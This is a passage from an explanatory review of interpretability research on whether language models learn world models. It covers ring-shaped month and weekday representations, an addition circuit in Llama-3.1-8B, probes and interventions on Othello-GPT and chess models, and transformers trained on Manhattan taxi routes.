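The months still form a ring when the data on how often they appear near each other is removed, which suggests that the ring does not come from those co-occurrences alone. Karkada and colleagues set all 144 month-with-month entries of M to zero, as if months occurred together exactly as often as chance predicts, and then computed new word vectors with 1,000 numbers each. The ring kept the months in the right order (with May again left out), and the similarities between their vectors closely matched the deleted entries.

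Other words had preserved the information. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. A second made-up table shows how this can restore a circle:

| | ski | blossom | beach | harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Spring | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Summer | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The winter row is the exact opposite of the summer row and at right angles to the spring and autumn rows, so the four rows lie evenly around a circle, even though no entry compares two seasons.

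The same happens in real text. After the deletion, ten strongly seasonal words were enough to put the twelve months in order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not, since they are no more common in one season than in another. The researchers had picked the seasonal words for their strong association with particular months, which made success more likely, but random words from the vocabulary also reduced the error, though more slowly.

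The number of coordinates matters as well. With 25,000 per word, the vectors could reproduce every entry of M, including the artificial zeros, and the ring would disappear. With 1,000, they can only keep patterns that many words share. Karkada and colleagues describe such a pattern with a hidden variable t, the time of year. Each seasonal word i has its own peak time and becomes more or less common around it:

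$$P(i\mid t)=P(i)\,\big[1+g(t-t_i)\big]$$

Averaging over the year gives

$$P_{ij}=P_iP_j\,\big[1+K(t_i-t_j)\big]$$

where K depends only on the gap between the two peaks. The regularity therefore no longer has to be assumed for months, because it follows from the seasons' effect on words. It also extends to every seasonal word. The eigenvalues of the yearly waves grow with the number of such words, so changing 144 entries barely affects them.

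### Mere statistics or a hidden variable?

These word vectors contain only statistics about words, so in one sense the result supports those who attribute the map in Llama-2 to word associations. But "mere statistics" usually suggests a record of which words go together, and a record of which months go together would not have survived the deletion. The order of the months could still be recovered from the vectors because the time of year affects which other words writers use, much as someone could sort undated diary pages by their mentions of snow and strawberries. The variable behind those effects is real, since the Earth's tilt causes the seasons that lead writers to mention skiing in December.

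Both sides might well quote this result, but on balance it favours the view that models recover a real variable, with some reservations.

 

The vectors recover the time of year as English-language writers describe it. Most English text about December comes from the northern hemisphere, where it is a winter month, although it is summer in Sydney. The kinks in the curve of years at the world wars are a similar distortion. The mathematical proof covers only word-vector algorithms. For transformers, Karkada and colleagues report that the shapes agree, but they don't prove that next-word training must produce them. A static vector calculates nothing, so the result can't meet Marcus's demand that a model be usable on new questions. It does weaken one objection, that ordinary prose is too vague for next-word training to find such variables, because no sentence has to state the order of the months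 if the use of thousands of words varies with the seasons.

In October 2026, Storan and colleagues extended the derivation from intervals on a line or ring to any symmetry, meaning any set of rearrangements that leaves the co-occurrences unchanged. For months, these rearrangements shift every month by the same number of places. For the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's chorales, they are transpositions and inversions, and the predicted arrangement matched the chords' vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

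Their third case concerns space. If the co-occurrence of two stars depends only on the angle between them in the sky, their vectors should follow waves on a sphere, and the slowest of these waves are the coordinates x, y and z. Word vectors from four old astronomy books (131,000 tokens) put the objects roughly in their true positions, with an average cosine of 0.55. The researchers had chosen books that read like star guides, so the text was unusually rich in positions. They also found the predicted sequence of waves in the activations of five of seven large language models.

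### Does the model use the circle?

A network could contain a ring simply because of its training text and never use it. GPT-2 suggests as much. Engels and colleagues gave three models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", and counted the right answers:

| Model | Weekdays, out of 49 | Months, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
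| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has both rings but does no better than guessing.

For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues intervened on the ring. They reduced the activations at the day's token to five principal components and fitted a probe that placed day α, numbered from 0 to 6, at

$$\big(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\ \sin(2\pi\alpha/7)\big)$$

They then moved the activation to another day's position on this circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. If the prompt asks which day is two days from Monday and they move Monday to Thursday's position, the answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday.

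In the early layers, this had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. Two numbers were therefore enough to determine which day the rest of the network used. In Mistral, the researchers also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the model's answer depended mainly on the point's angle around the circle.

This is good evidence that the network reads the ring, but it doesn't show that it adds two days by turning two-sevenths of the way round, as small networks trained only on this kind of arithmetic do. Later layers could instead treat each position as a label for a day and do the sum another way.

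### What lies between two days

If the ring represented time itself, the points between Monday and Tuesday should correspond to times such as Monday night. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea further, mainly on the base model Llama-3.1-8B. They found the same shifts, but clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved a day about as far.

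They then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and pushed the activation for Wednesday halfway towards the next or previous day. The predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along a separate direction off the ring, which distinguishes early from late, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore represents the time of day outside the ring.

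The positions between days don't seem to represent uncertainty about the day either. In sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", growing uncertainty moved the activation from one day's position towards the centre of the ring, rather than round it towards the other day. When Gupta and colleagues moved an activation steadily round the ring in an early layer, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

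This fits the derivation from word counts, which assigns positions to words but not to the gaps between them. The same need not be true of everything with a similar shape, because there are only seven weekdays, whereas years and places are much more closely spaced. When Karkada and colleagues treated each of the 365 calendar dates as a single word, the dates filled in the predicted curve.

### Adding in base ten

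Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What is six months after August?" They found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than rotating around a twelve-month circle.

They first looked for where the network combines the month with the number. To do this, they searched for a small set of directions along which swapping the activation between two prompts changes the answer as predicted. At the last token of the prompt, they could swap the starting month almost perfectly just before the feed-forward block of layer 18. Just after that block, the success rate fell by about 80 percentage points, and swaps of the final answer began to work. The block had evidently combined the two inputs. Yet using a probe, they found no ring of answer months at that token until layers 22 to 25.

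Swapping activations between tasks showed that the block had computed the full sum. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying from "six months after August" into a plain sum produced 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. Month questions with sums of 9 and 21 gave different numbers, although both sums stand for September and would fall on the same point of a twelve-month circle.

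The network does use circles for this addition, but they follow decimal notation. One repeats every 10 numbers and so tracks the last digit, another repeats every 5, and a third repeats every 2, which separates odd from even. Feucht and colleagues found these circles with probes fitted only to ordinary sums, then used them to change the network's answers about months, weekdays and hours. They had to amplify their intervention tenfold, which suggests that the network also relies on something these probes don't detect.

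About 0.2% of the neurons in the block, 28 in all, do most of the adding. Switching them off cut the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the block lowered it only to 86%.

These findings are compatible with the earlier interventions. Engels and colleagues changed the network's starting month in early layers, at the month's token, whereas the addition happens later, at the end of the prompt. The ring seems to help identify the month, and a general mechanism then does the addition.

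This result is arguably stronger evidence in the dispute about next-word training than a rotating circle would have been. A base model connects "August" with 8 and applies the same addition to months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers, which is close to the general use that Marcus asks for. But it does so unreliably. Feucht and colleagues report 82% accuracy for months when the interval is at most a year, with most errors where the answer passes December. For longer intervals, the network often computed the right sum but gave the wrong month. For example, when asked for the month twenty months after October, it could reach 30 but fail to convert that to June.

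The study covers one model and only questions that count forwards. It doesn't explain how the network converts 14 to February, or how it would work out the number of months from July to September. The ring may matter more for questions about closeness, such as whether March is nearer to May or to October, because the distances between its points already show which month is nearer.

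## A model trained on Othello moves and the board it tracks

The arrangement of cities or months is fixed, so a model can store it in its weights once. The position in a board game changes with every move, so a model that tracks it has to produce a new arrangement each time. Fixed word associations can't supply one, because a static vector for the square C5 is the same whoever holds the square. The list of moves also determines the position exactly, so researchers can check a probe's reading of every square.

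*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) trained transformers on written chess moves and used prompts to test whether their predictions fitted the board position. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked for a representation of the board inside the network. They chose Othello, which has simpler rules than chess but still far too many possible games for a network to memorise.

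### Lists of moves and no board

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 8 by 8 squares, starting with four discs in the centre. A new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. Suppose that black is to move and that only one row matters:

| A3 | B3 | C3 | D3 | Can black play D3? |
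|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | White | Empty | Yes, and B3 and C3 turn black |
| White | White | White | Empty | No, there is no black disc at the far end |
| Black | White | Black | Empty | No, there is no white disc next to D3 |

A disc can change colour several times after a player places it, but the list of moves doesn't record these changes. To predict which moves are legal, a program has to account for them somehow.

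Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. Each token started as a random vector, so nothing in the input marked which squares were neighbours or which player had moved. The model learned to predict the next move in the same way a language model learns to predict the next word.

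On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy on data that excluded one of the four possible opening moves, and therefore a quarter of all possible games. That copy's top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time. Different orders of moves can lead to the same position, so its training data probably included some of the test positions, but none of the test sequences that led to them.

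### Reading and changing the squares

Li and colleagues then fitted probes that classified each square as empty, black or white from the activation at the latest move. Linear probes had error rates above 20% at every layer. A nonlinear probe misclassified 1.7% of squares at the seventh layer. The same kind of probe misclassified 26.2% on an untrained network, so the low error rate depended on what the trained network had learned.

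The comparison with the untrained network doesn't show whether Othello-GPT itself computes the board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that training might only have arranged the information about past moves in a form that lets the nonlinear probe compute the board.

The interventions are better evidence. Li and colleagues adjusted the activation at the last move until the probe classified one chosen square as a different colour, much as Chen and colleagues later changed the represented locations of cities in GPT-Neo. In one example game, changing a disc's colour at a single layer had little lasting effect because the next layer restored the original colour. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit in five successive layers.

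If the altered board allows N legal moves, the network's N most probable moves should be exactly those. Li and colleagues counted each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. Over 1,000 edits, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when its original predictions were scored against the altered boards. In a second set of 1,000 edits, which produced boards that no legal game could reach, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit.

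The unreachable boards are the hardest result for a sceptic to explain. No game in the training data leads to such a position, so the network can't have stored which moves follow it. Yet it predicts the legal moves once its activations are edited to encode the altered squares. This meets Harding's conditions for a representation, including the disputed condition that a representation can be wrong. After an edit, the activations misdescribe the actual game, and the network predicts moves for the board they encode.

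Li and colleagues edited only the last token and checked only the next move, so their experiment doesn't show whether an altered disc would stay altered for the rest of the game. The architecture gives some reason to doubt that it would. Othello-GPT computes a board at each token from the moves so far instead of keeping one board and revising it, and the unedited tokens still contain the original game.

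### Whose disc it is

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a linear probe can read the board almost perfectly if the labels mark each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. At one late layer, this change raised accuracy from 74.8% to 99.6%.

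A little algebra shows why the labels make such a difference. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. With 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, the colour is

$$c = m\,p$$

Suppose the activation contains m and p, and a linear probe computes am + bp + k, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. For black discs, m and p are either both 1 or both −1. The probe's outputs for these two cases add up to 2k, so k must be positive. For white discs, m and p have opposite signs, and the two outputs again add up to 2k, so k must be negative. No weights can satisfy both requirements. A nonlinear probe can multiply m by p, which explains why Li and colleagues needed one.

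The coding suits the game because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that draw on only every second move, some on the current player's moves and others on the opponent's.

A network can't always determine whose turn it is by alternating between players, because a player with no legal move has to pass and the list of moves doesn't mark the pass. A network that always switched sides would try to predict a move for the player who has none. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) found that Othello-GPT still predicts a legal move 98.67% of the time after a pass, so it must usually detect the pass from the earlier moves.

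With linear directions for each square, Nanda and colleagues could edit the board by adding a vector:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, v$$

where v is the direction for, say, "C5 is mine" and α sets the size of the push. This changed the predicted moves as well as the earlier method had, with 0.10 errors on average. Pushing towards "empty" removed a disc altogether and left only 0.02 errors. The simplicity of the edit largely answers the worry that the probe had computed the board.

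Anyone who had tried only linear probes for black and white would have wrongly concluded that the network had no linear representation of the board. Probes for latitude might fail on unseen continents for a similar reason, if the network encodes places in some other way, though nobody has found such an encoding.

Garg's study also supplies the kind of baseline that was missing from the first reports about Llama-2. He asked how much of the board one could predict from who had placed each disc and when, without ever working out a capture. The answer was about 80% of squares, partly because many squares are simply empty. On occupied squares alone it was about 65%. The linear probe for black and white falls below the overall baseline, so its score is no evidence of a board. For "mine" and "yours", the baseline is 81% and the linear probe reaches 98.6%. The share of the possible improvement that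 the probe achieves is

$$U=\frac{0.986-0.81}{1-0.81}\approx 0.92$$

In Othello, the moves completely determine the board, so captures account for the whole gap between 81% and 100%, and the model's activations contain most of that information. The other baselines in this debate leave some doubt about what a perfect score would mean.

### One board or many small rules?

Othello-GPT has too few layers to follow a game by updating the board after every move. Nanda and colleagues note that a game of 60 moves would need about 60 layers, and the network has eight. It must therefore get the board right some other way.

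A 2024 analysis argued that the network had learned "a bag of heuristics", and *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) extends that analysis. One neuron applies a typical rule: if the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, it pushes the network towards representing B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". The rule checks that the squares are occupied but not who owns them, so it is sometimes wrong, and other rules have to outweigh it. It also doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. Neurons in later layers detect particular lines of discs that make a move to a particular square legal.

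Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a chain of at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In one of the later layers, these trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced the rule-following neurons with their trees, but it did much worse when they removed those neurons.

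Singh and colleagues also tested individual patterns by switching off the neurons that detect a particular diagonal. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases when that diagonal made the square legal, but in only 8% when a different line did. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe, but the network usually has some other way to find the move. They cite one candidate, circuits described by Maar (2025) that pass changes of ownership from one move to the next and don't follow simple rules.

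This objection is largely compatible with the intervention results. Early rules change the activations for each square, and later rules use those activations to find legal moves. Editing the activations changes the input to the later rules, so the predictions should change whether the network computed the original board with a single algorithm or with hundreds of local rules. The results on unreachable boards don't distinguish the two either, because a rule about four squares in a row works equally well on an impossible board, provided the same arrangement of four discs can occur in a real game.

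The heuristics weaken the idea that all the network's predictions are computed from a complete board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the correct board. As the board fills up, an empty square becomes more likely to be legal, so simpler clues may be enough. Yet editing the network's internal board still worked in the second half of the game, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edit. The network therefore seems to use both the board and simpler clues.

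A set of mostly correct rules should also fail occasionally, whereas a short program for Othello never does. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability that Othello-GPT gives to all illegal moves. The total is low for most of the game but rises to 7.1% by move 58. This measure is stricter than the original 0.01% error rate, which counted only the top prediction. The probes also lose accuracy late in the game. Nanda and colleagues leave open whether the network has trouble computing those boards or just doesn't need them.

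The network may store the board in a more orderly way than it computes it. The linear probes use a separate direction for each combination of square and state. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) showed that these directions can be rebuilt from one set of vectors for squares, another for colours, and a matrix that combines them. The vectors partly reflect the layout of the board, so the representation is more than a collection of unrelated labels.

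Different networks also learn to track the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They report that the models learned very similar features of the board, and that they could match these features to the actual board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples.

The argument about next-word training depends on whether the network represents the board and uses that representation. Marcus's definition of a world model requires stability but not a short algorithm. The heuristics could undermine that stability, since rules tied to particular patterns are likely to fail on combinations that were rare in training.

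### Chess and the white bishops

In a 2023 essay, Marcus conjectured that ChatGPT could not reliably count the white bishops after 37 moves of a chess game. He also doubted that it could explain what had happened to a pawn captured a few moves earlier. He allowed that there might be "a state in game space" inside the model, but denied that the model could use it flexibly.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, found a representation of the board in a model trained on real chess games. The model was trained only to predict the next character of the written game. Linear probes could read the board from its activations, and editing those activations changed the board the model used to choose its moves. The model also learned to estimate the players' skill, which helps with prediction because beginners and experts play different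 moves. Adding a vector for skill to the activations raised its win rate by up to 2.6 times.

A researcher who can read the whole board with a probe can count the bishops, but can't ask the model to count them, because it outputs only chess moves. Karvonen's result therefore supports what Marcus conceded in his remark but doesn't test the rest. The model uses its board to predict moves, which is what training rewarded. To answer a question about a captured pawn, it would also need a connection between the board and ordinary language.

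General language models have that connection, but many of them track the board poorly. *ChessArena* (2025) gave most of the models it tested a list of legal moves because they couldn't play effectively without one. Some still made illegal moves more than 5% of the time. Its blindfold games, in which models must rely on the earlier conversation, were especially hard. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), which tested over 50 models, OpenAI's o3 at its low reasoning setting was rated only 758 against chess programs, roughly a beginner's level.

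The pattern of errors also fits Marcus's explanation. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) compared three generations of models on positions that ranged from familiar to very unusual. In every generation, illegal moves became more frequent as the positions became less familiar. The chess program Lc0 made no illegal moves. The trend could arise because the models computed the board less accurately in unfamiliar positions, but it could also arise if they had the right board and fell back on common moves.

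None of this tests the bishop question directly. Counting bishops is easier than choosing a legal move, since it only requires noticing whether a bishop was captured. A chatbot can also write down the position and update it, as Astra did in its puzzle games. *ChessArena* suggests that models play much worse when they aren't allowed to write out their reasoning. Models released since these tests may well pass Marcus's challenge with such notes, but that would show they can keep a record in text, not that they hold the board in their activations.

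### From a closed game to ordinary text

Othello-GPT refutes the strong version of Marcus's claim about next-word training, but it says less about the weaker version, which concerns ordinary text.

The difference comes partly from what training rewards. In a game of random legal moves, the board is nearly all there is to learn, because it determines which moves can come next. In prose, whether a character is in the kitchen or the garden affects only a few words on a page, so a network can predict most of the text well without tracking where she is.

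The quantity and variety of games matter too. Li and colleagues trained a second network on about 112,000 championship games, less than 1% of the number of random games. Its top move was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best nonlinear probe misread 9.4% of squares. Experts also play strategically, so the amount of data may not be the only cause of these errors. Cao and colleagues mention that this network can also treat the same board differently depending on the opening that led to it. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* found that, with small datasets, giving models the actual position during training improved their performance, which suggests that models learn the board slowly from moves alone.

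A list of moves is also complete and truthful, so Othello-GPT never has to infer missing moves or detect false ones. A story, by contrast, might put a character in the kitchen in one paragraph and in the car two paragraphs later, leaving the reader to infer that she walked out of the house. Another character might lie about where she went.

The heuristics suggest a more basic difference between Othello and stories. Every Othello game uses the same 64 squares, so a network can learn separate rules for each square, and 20 million games give it plenty of practice with each. A story can introduce a house and people that appear in no other text, so a network can't already have a neuron for each room. It needs a general way of connecting a person with a place, which training on a board with fixed squares doesn't require it to learn.

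## A model trained on taxi routes and its map of Manhattan

Following a list of compass directions from a known street corner leads to one particular corner, just as a list of Othello moves leads to one board position. To predict which directions can come next, a program needs some equivalent of a street map and a record of where the taxi is. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on such lists for Manhattan and concluded that the models were very far from recovering its street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal workings of one of the same transformers and reported a "highly faithful" map.

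### Three sets of routes

Vafa and colleagues started from records of New York taxi rides in early 2014, which give the pickup and drop-off points but not the route. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments, each labelled with one of eight compass directions. A training sequence names the origin and the destination, lists the direction of each block driven, and closes with an end marker. Nothing in it states where an intersection is or which others it adjoins. The researchers generated the routes in three ways and trained a separate model on each set:

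| Training routes | How they arise | Sequences | Tokens | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | The shortest route for each real ride | 2.9 million | 120 million | 89 million |
| Noisy shortest paths | The same, after random changes to street lengths that imitate traffic | 31 million | 1.7 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Random walks | Random turns from a random corner | 91 million | 4.7 billion | 1.5 billion |

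In a random walk, the destination is simply the corner where the walk stops.

When given pairs of origin and destination that were not in their training data, the three models produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible. Each model's most probable next turn was almost always legal. A linear probe on the last layer identified the taxi's current intersection in 91% of cases for the shortest-path model, 92% for the noisy one and 99% for the random-walk one.

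Vafa and colleagues argue that a model can get nearly every next turn right while knowing hardly anything about the map. Their example is a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is rarely full.

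### Same corner, same continuations

The researchers based a stricter test on automata theory. A deterministic finite automaton has a limited number of states, and the current state and the next input determine the next state. A taxi ride fits this description, with the current corner and the destination as the state. Under the Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, two states are distinct only if some sequence of inputs is possible from one and not from the other. So two routes that reach the same corner, with the same destination, should allow exactly the same continuations, while routes that reach different corners should differ in at least one.

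A grid of four corners is enough to show both requirements, leaving destinations aside. Two-way streets run along its west, south and east sides, and there is no street along the north side:

| Corner | Legal turns |
|---|---|
| North-west | South |
| North-east | South |
| South-west | North, east |
| South-east | North, west |

A taxi can drive north and come back south, or drive east and come back west. Both routes end where they began, so a model should allow the same continuations after each. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as allowed if the model gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. If the model gives "east" a probability of 40% after one route and 0.5% after the other, it fails this pair. The compression score is, in effect, the share of such pairs that the model passes.

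Now suppose that one taxi drives north from the south-west corner, and another drives east and then north. They end up at different corners, but both can only go south next, so the next turn can't reveal whether a model tells them apart. One turn later it can, because "south, east" is legal only from the north-west. Let T be the set of shortest continuations that are legal from the first corner but not from the second, and M the set of shortest continuations that the model allows after the first route but not after the second. The two distinction scores are

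$$\text{recall}=\frac{\#\{x\in T:\ \text{the model allows } x \text{ after route 1 only}\}}{\#T}$$

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\#\{x\in M:\ x \text{ is legal from corner 1 only}\}}{\#M}$$

With at most two turns, T contains only "south, east". A model that treats the two corners as one place allows this sequence after both routes or after neither, so its recall is 0. A better model allows it only after the first route and has a recall of 1. But if that model also allows an immediate "west" only after the first route, although no street runs west there, M has two members and precision drops to 1/2.

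For Manhattan, Vafa and colleagues estimated these scores by sampling continuations:

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| A perfect map | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model distinguishes corners almost perfectly but fails half of the compression pairs. Rare errors could explain that failure rate, because the researchers sampled thirty continuations for each pair and failed the pair if any turn in any continuation fell below the threshold. With continuations of 70 turns, a pair passes only if all 2,100 turns do. A model that missed the threshold on one turn in 3,000, independently each time, would fail about half of its pairs.

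The threshold also affects the random-walk model's scores more than the others'. When Vafa and colleagues lowered it from 1% to 0.01%, the random-walk model scored 0.79 on compression and at least 0.97 on both distinction scores, while the other two models stayed below 0.4 on all three. At a threshold of one in a million, the random-walk model's compression score reached 0.99, but its distinction recall fell to 0.11.

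Next-word training can produce a model that passes these tests. The Othello network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 for both kinds of distinction, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression. Vafa and colleagues also gave chatbots statements about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with a single solution but scored only 0.21 for compression. When two sets of statements left the same seatings possible, it often accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other. This is the instability Marcus complains of, though GPT-4 is a 2023 product that had further training after next-word training.

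### Drawing a map from the answers

To show what the low scores meant, Vafa and colleagues drew the map that each model's routes implied. They had each model generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of corners, and an algorithm traced each route from its origin. It drew the real street wherever a turn was legal. Otherwise, it added a false street labelled with the direction the model had given, leading to whichever nearby corner let the rest of the route continue for longest. The map for the random-walk model contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers above other streets.

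A model with a perfect map might still produce a few such streets through errors in writing out routes. As a control, the researchers took correct routes and mislabelled a street in 20% of them, since about 20% of the model's own routes were invalid. The map drawn from these corrupted routes was much closer to the real one than the model's map was.

The control matches the number of bad routes but not the kind of error. In the control, a route with a mislabelled street still continues from the correct corner. If a driver with a perfect map is mistaken about which corner he is at, his next several turns may fit some other part of town, and the algorithm has to invent streets to fit them. The control therefore rules out isolated slips as the explanation for the invented streets, but it doesn't rule out that the model has a good map and tracks the taxi's position incorrectly.

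### Forced detours

The detour test comes closer to what Marcus asks of a world model, because it requires the model to use its knowledge in a situation that training did not prepare it for. At each turn, with a fixed probability, Vafa and colleagues replaced the model's choice with another legal turn and let it continue from there. The destination always remained reachable. This is the share of routes that were still valid when they chose the replacement turns at random:

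| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The shortest-path routes average about 38 turns, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn would put a detour in roughly a third of them. The model's success rate fell by 30 percentage points, so almost any detour made it fail, even though it could produce the shortest route between two intersections it had never seen paired.

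The random-walk model's success rate barely dropped until the researchers overrode three-quarters of its turns. When they overrode that many with the legal turn it rated least likely, instead of a random one, its success rate fell to 0.51. Even in the original study, this model looked much better than the general verdict suggests.

### The map inside the random-walk model

Beckmann and colleagues focused on the random-walk model. For each intersection, they averaged the activations from moments when a taxi was there, then subtracted the average over all moments to get one direction per intersection. To read the taxi's position, they found the intersection whose average was closest to the current activation. At layer 18, this method identified the right intersection 99.7% of the time on new rides.

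The original probe had already shown that position was readable. To find out whether the network uses it, Beckmann and colleagues looked for pairs of corners, X and T, that are both one block from the same destination but in different directions. With the taxi at X, they edited the activation at layer 11:

$$h' = h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X$$

where u is the direction for each corner. If the network navigates by this position, its next turn should now be the one that leads from T to the destination. In a set of 200 cases, it was in 93%. Without the edit this never happened, and with the direction of a random intersection it happened in 8%. Over nearly 25,000 cases, the edit worked more often than not for 94% of the intersections that could be tested. The earlier attempt to move Tokyo to Buenos Aires inside GPT-Neo, by contrast, did not change the model's final answer.

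A street map also has to show how corners connect. Beckmann and colleagues inserted the direction for one corner into an otherwise neutral prompt, supplied a turn, and measured which corner's direction grew most afterwards. The correct next corner ranked first among 4,516 candidates for 77% of streets and in the top five for 93%. They also fitted a linear probe for each compass direction to predict the next corner from the activations during ordinary rides. The probes were right 89% of the time for starting corners left out of the fitting, so they can't simply have memorised the streets. With shuffled labels, they were right 0.03% of the time.

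A linear probe predicted the latitude and longitude of held-out intersections from the network's activations with an R² of 0.99, although the network never received coordinates. The same probe reached about 0.5 on an untrained network, probably because taxis at neighbouring corners tend to share origins and destinations. Beckmann and colleagues don't claim that the network uses these coordinates.

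The model keeps track of where the taxi is. When researchers erased the position information stored at earlier tokens, the share of rides in which they could read the current position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Erasing the directions of past turns lowered it only to 99.0%. When they kept only the last six positions, they could still read the current one in 91.7% of rides. The model therefore works out the new position largely from recent ones, instead of adding up the whole list of turns each time. This is persistence in the sense of following a changing situation, and it resembles the ant's dead reckoning. But like Othello-GPT, the model has too few layers to make one update per turn over a long ride, so some estimate that takes less computation must help.

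To choose which street to take, the network uses what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a ring in the activations that encodes the bearing of the destination. When they set it to a chosen bearing at each turn, the taxi travelled in roughly that direction, with a median error of 18 degrees over 12 turns. When they removed it, more than 99% of turns remained legal, but the share of rides that reached distant destinations fell from 94% to 23%. Removing a random plane in the activations instead made no difference.

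### Why the model still makes illegal turns

The routes used to reconstruct the map connected random pairs of points that were typically 32 blocks apart, while a typical training walk ended 9 blocks from its origin. Beckmann and colleagues looked at moments when a taxi had already made at least 60 turns and still had at least 20 to go. These moments make up 0.1% of the training distribution and 5.4% of the test distribution, but they account for 57% of the illegal turns.

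They attribute these errors to superposition, in which the directions that represent different intersections overlap. The network represents thousands of intersections with directions that lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles. An activation that marks one intersection therefore partly matches others. Normally the true intersection's signal is far stronger than the rest. Late in a long ride, with the destination still distant, that signal weakens and the noise grows. The best match may then be the wrong intersection, and the network tends to choose turns that are legal there.

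Interventions support this account. Removing the noise just before an illegal turn cut the probability of illegal turns by between 63% and 90%, depending on the type of failure. Beckmann and colleagues also caused the error by adding the direction for a wrong corner to 400 healthy activations. At the higher strengths, the network's top-ranked turn became illegal in over 40% of cases, and every one of those turns was legal at the wrong corner. This satisfies Harding's disputed condition, since the network can represent the taxi as being in the wrong place and predict turns that fit that place.

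Confusing two corners is usually harmless, because corners with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions. A network that mixes up two such corners still makes a legal turn and can often recover its position from earlier tokens.

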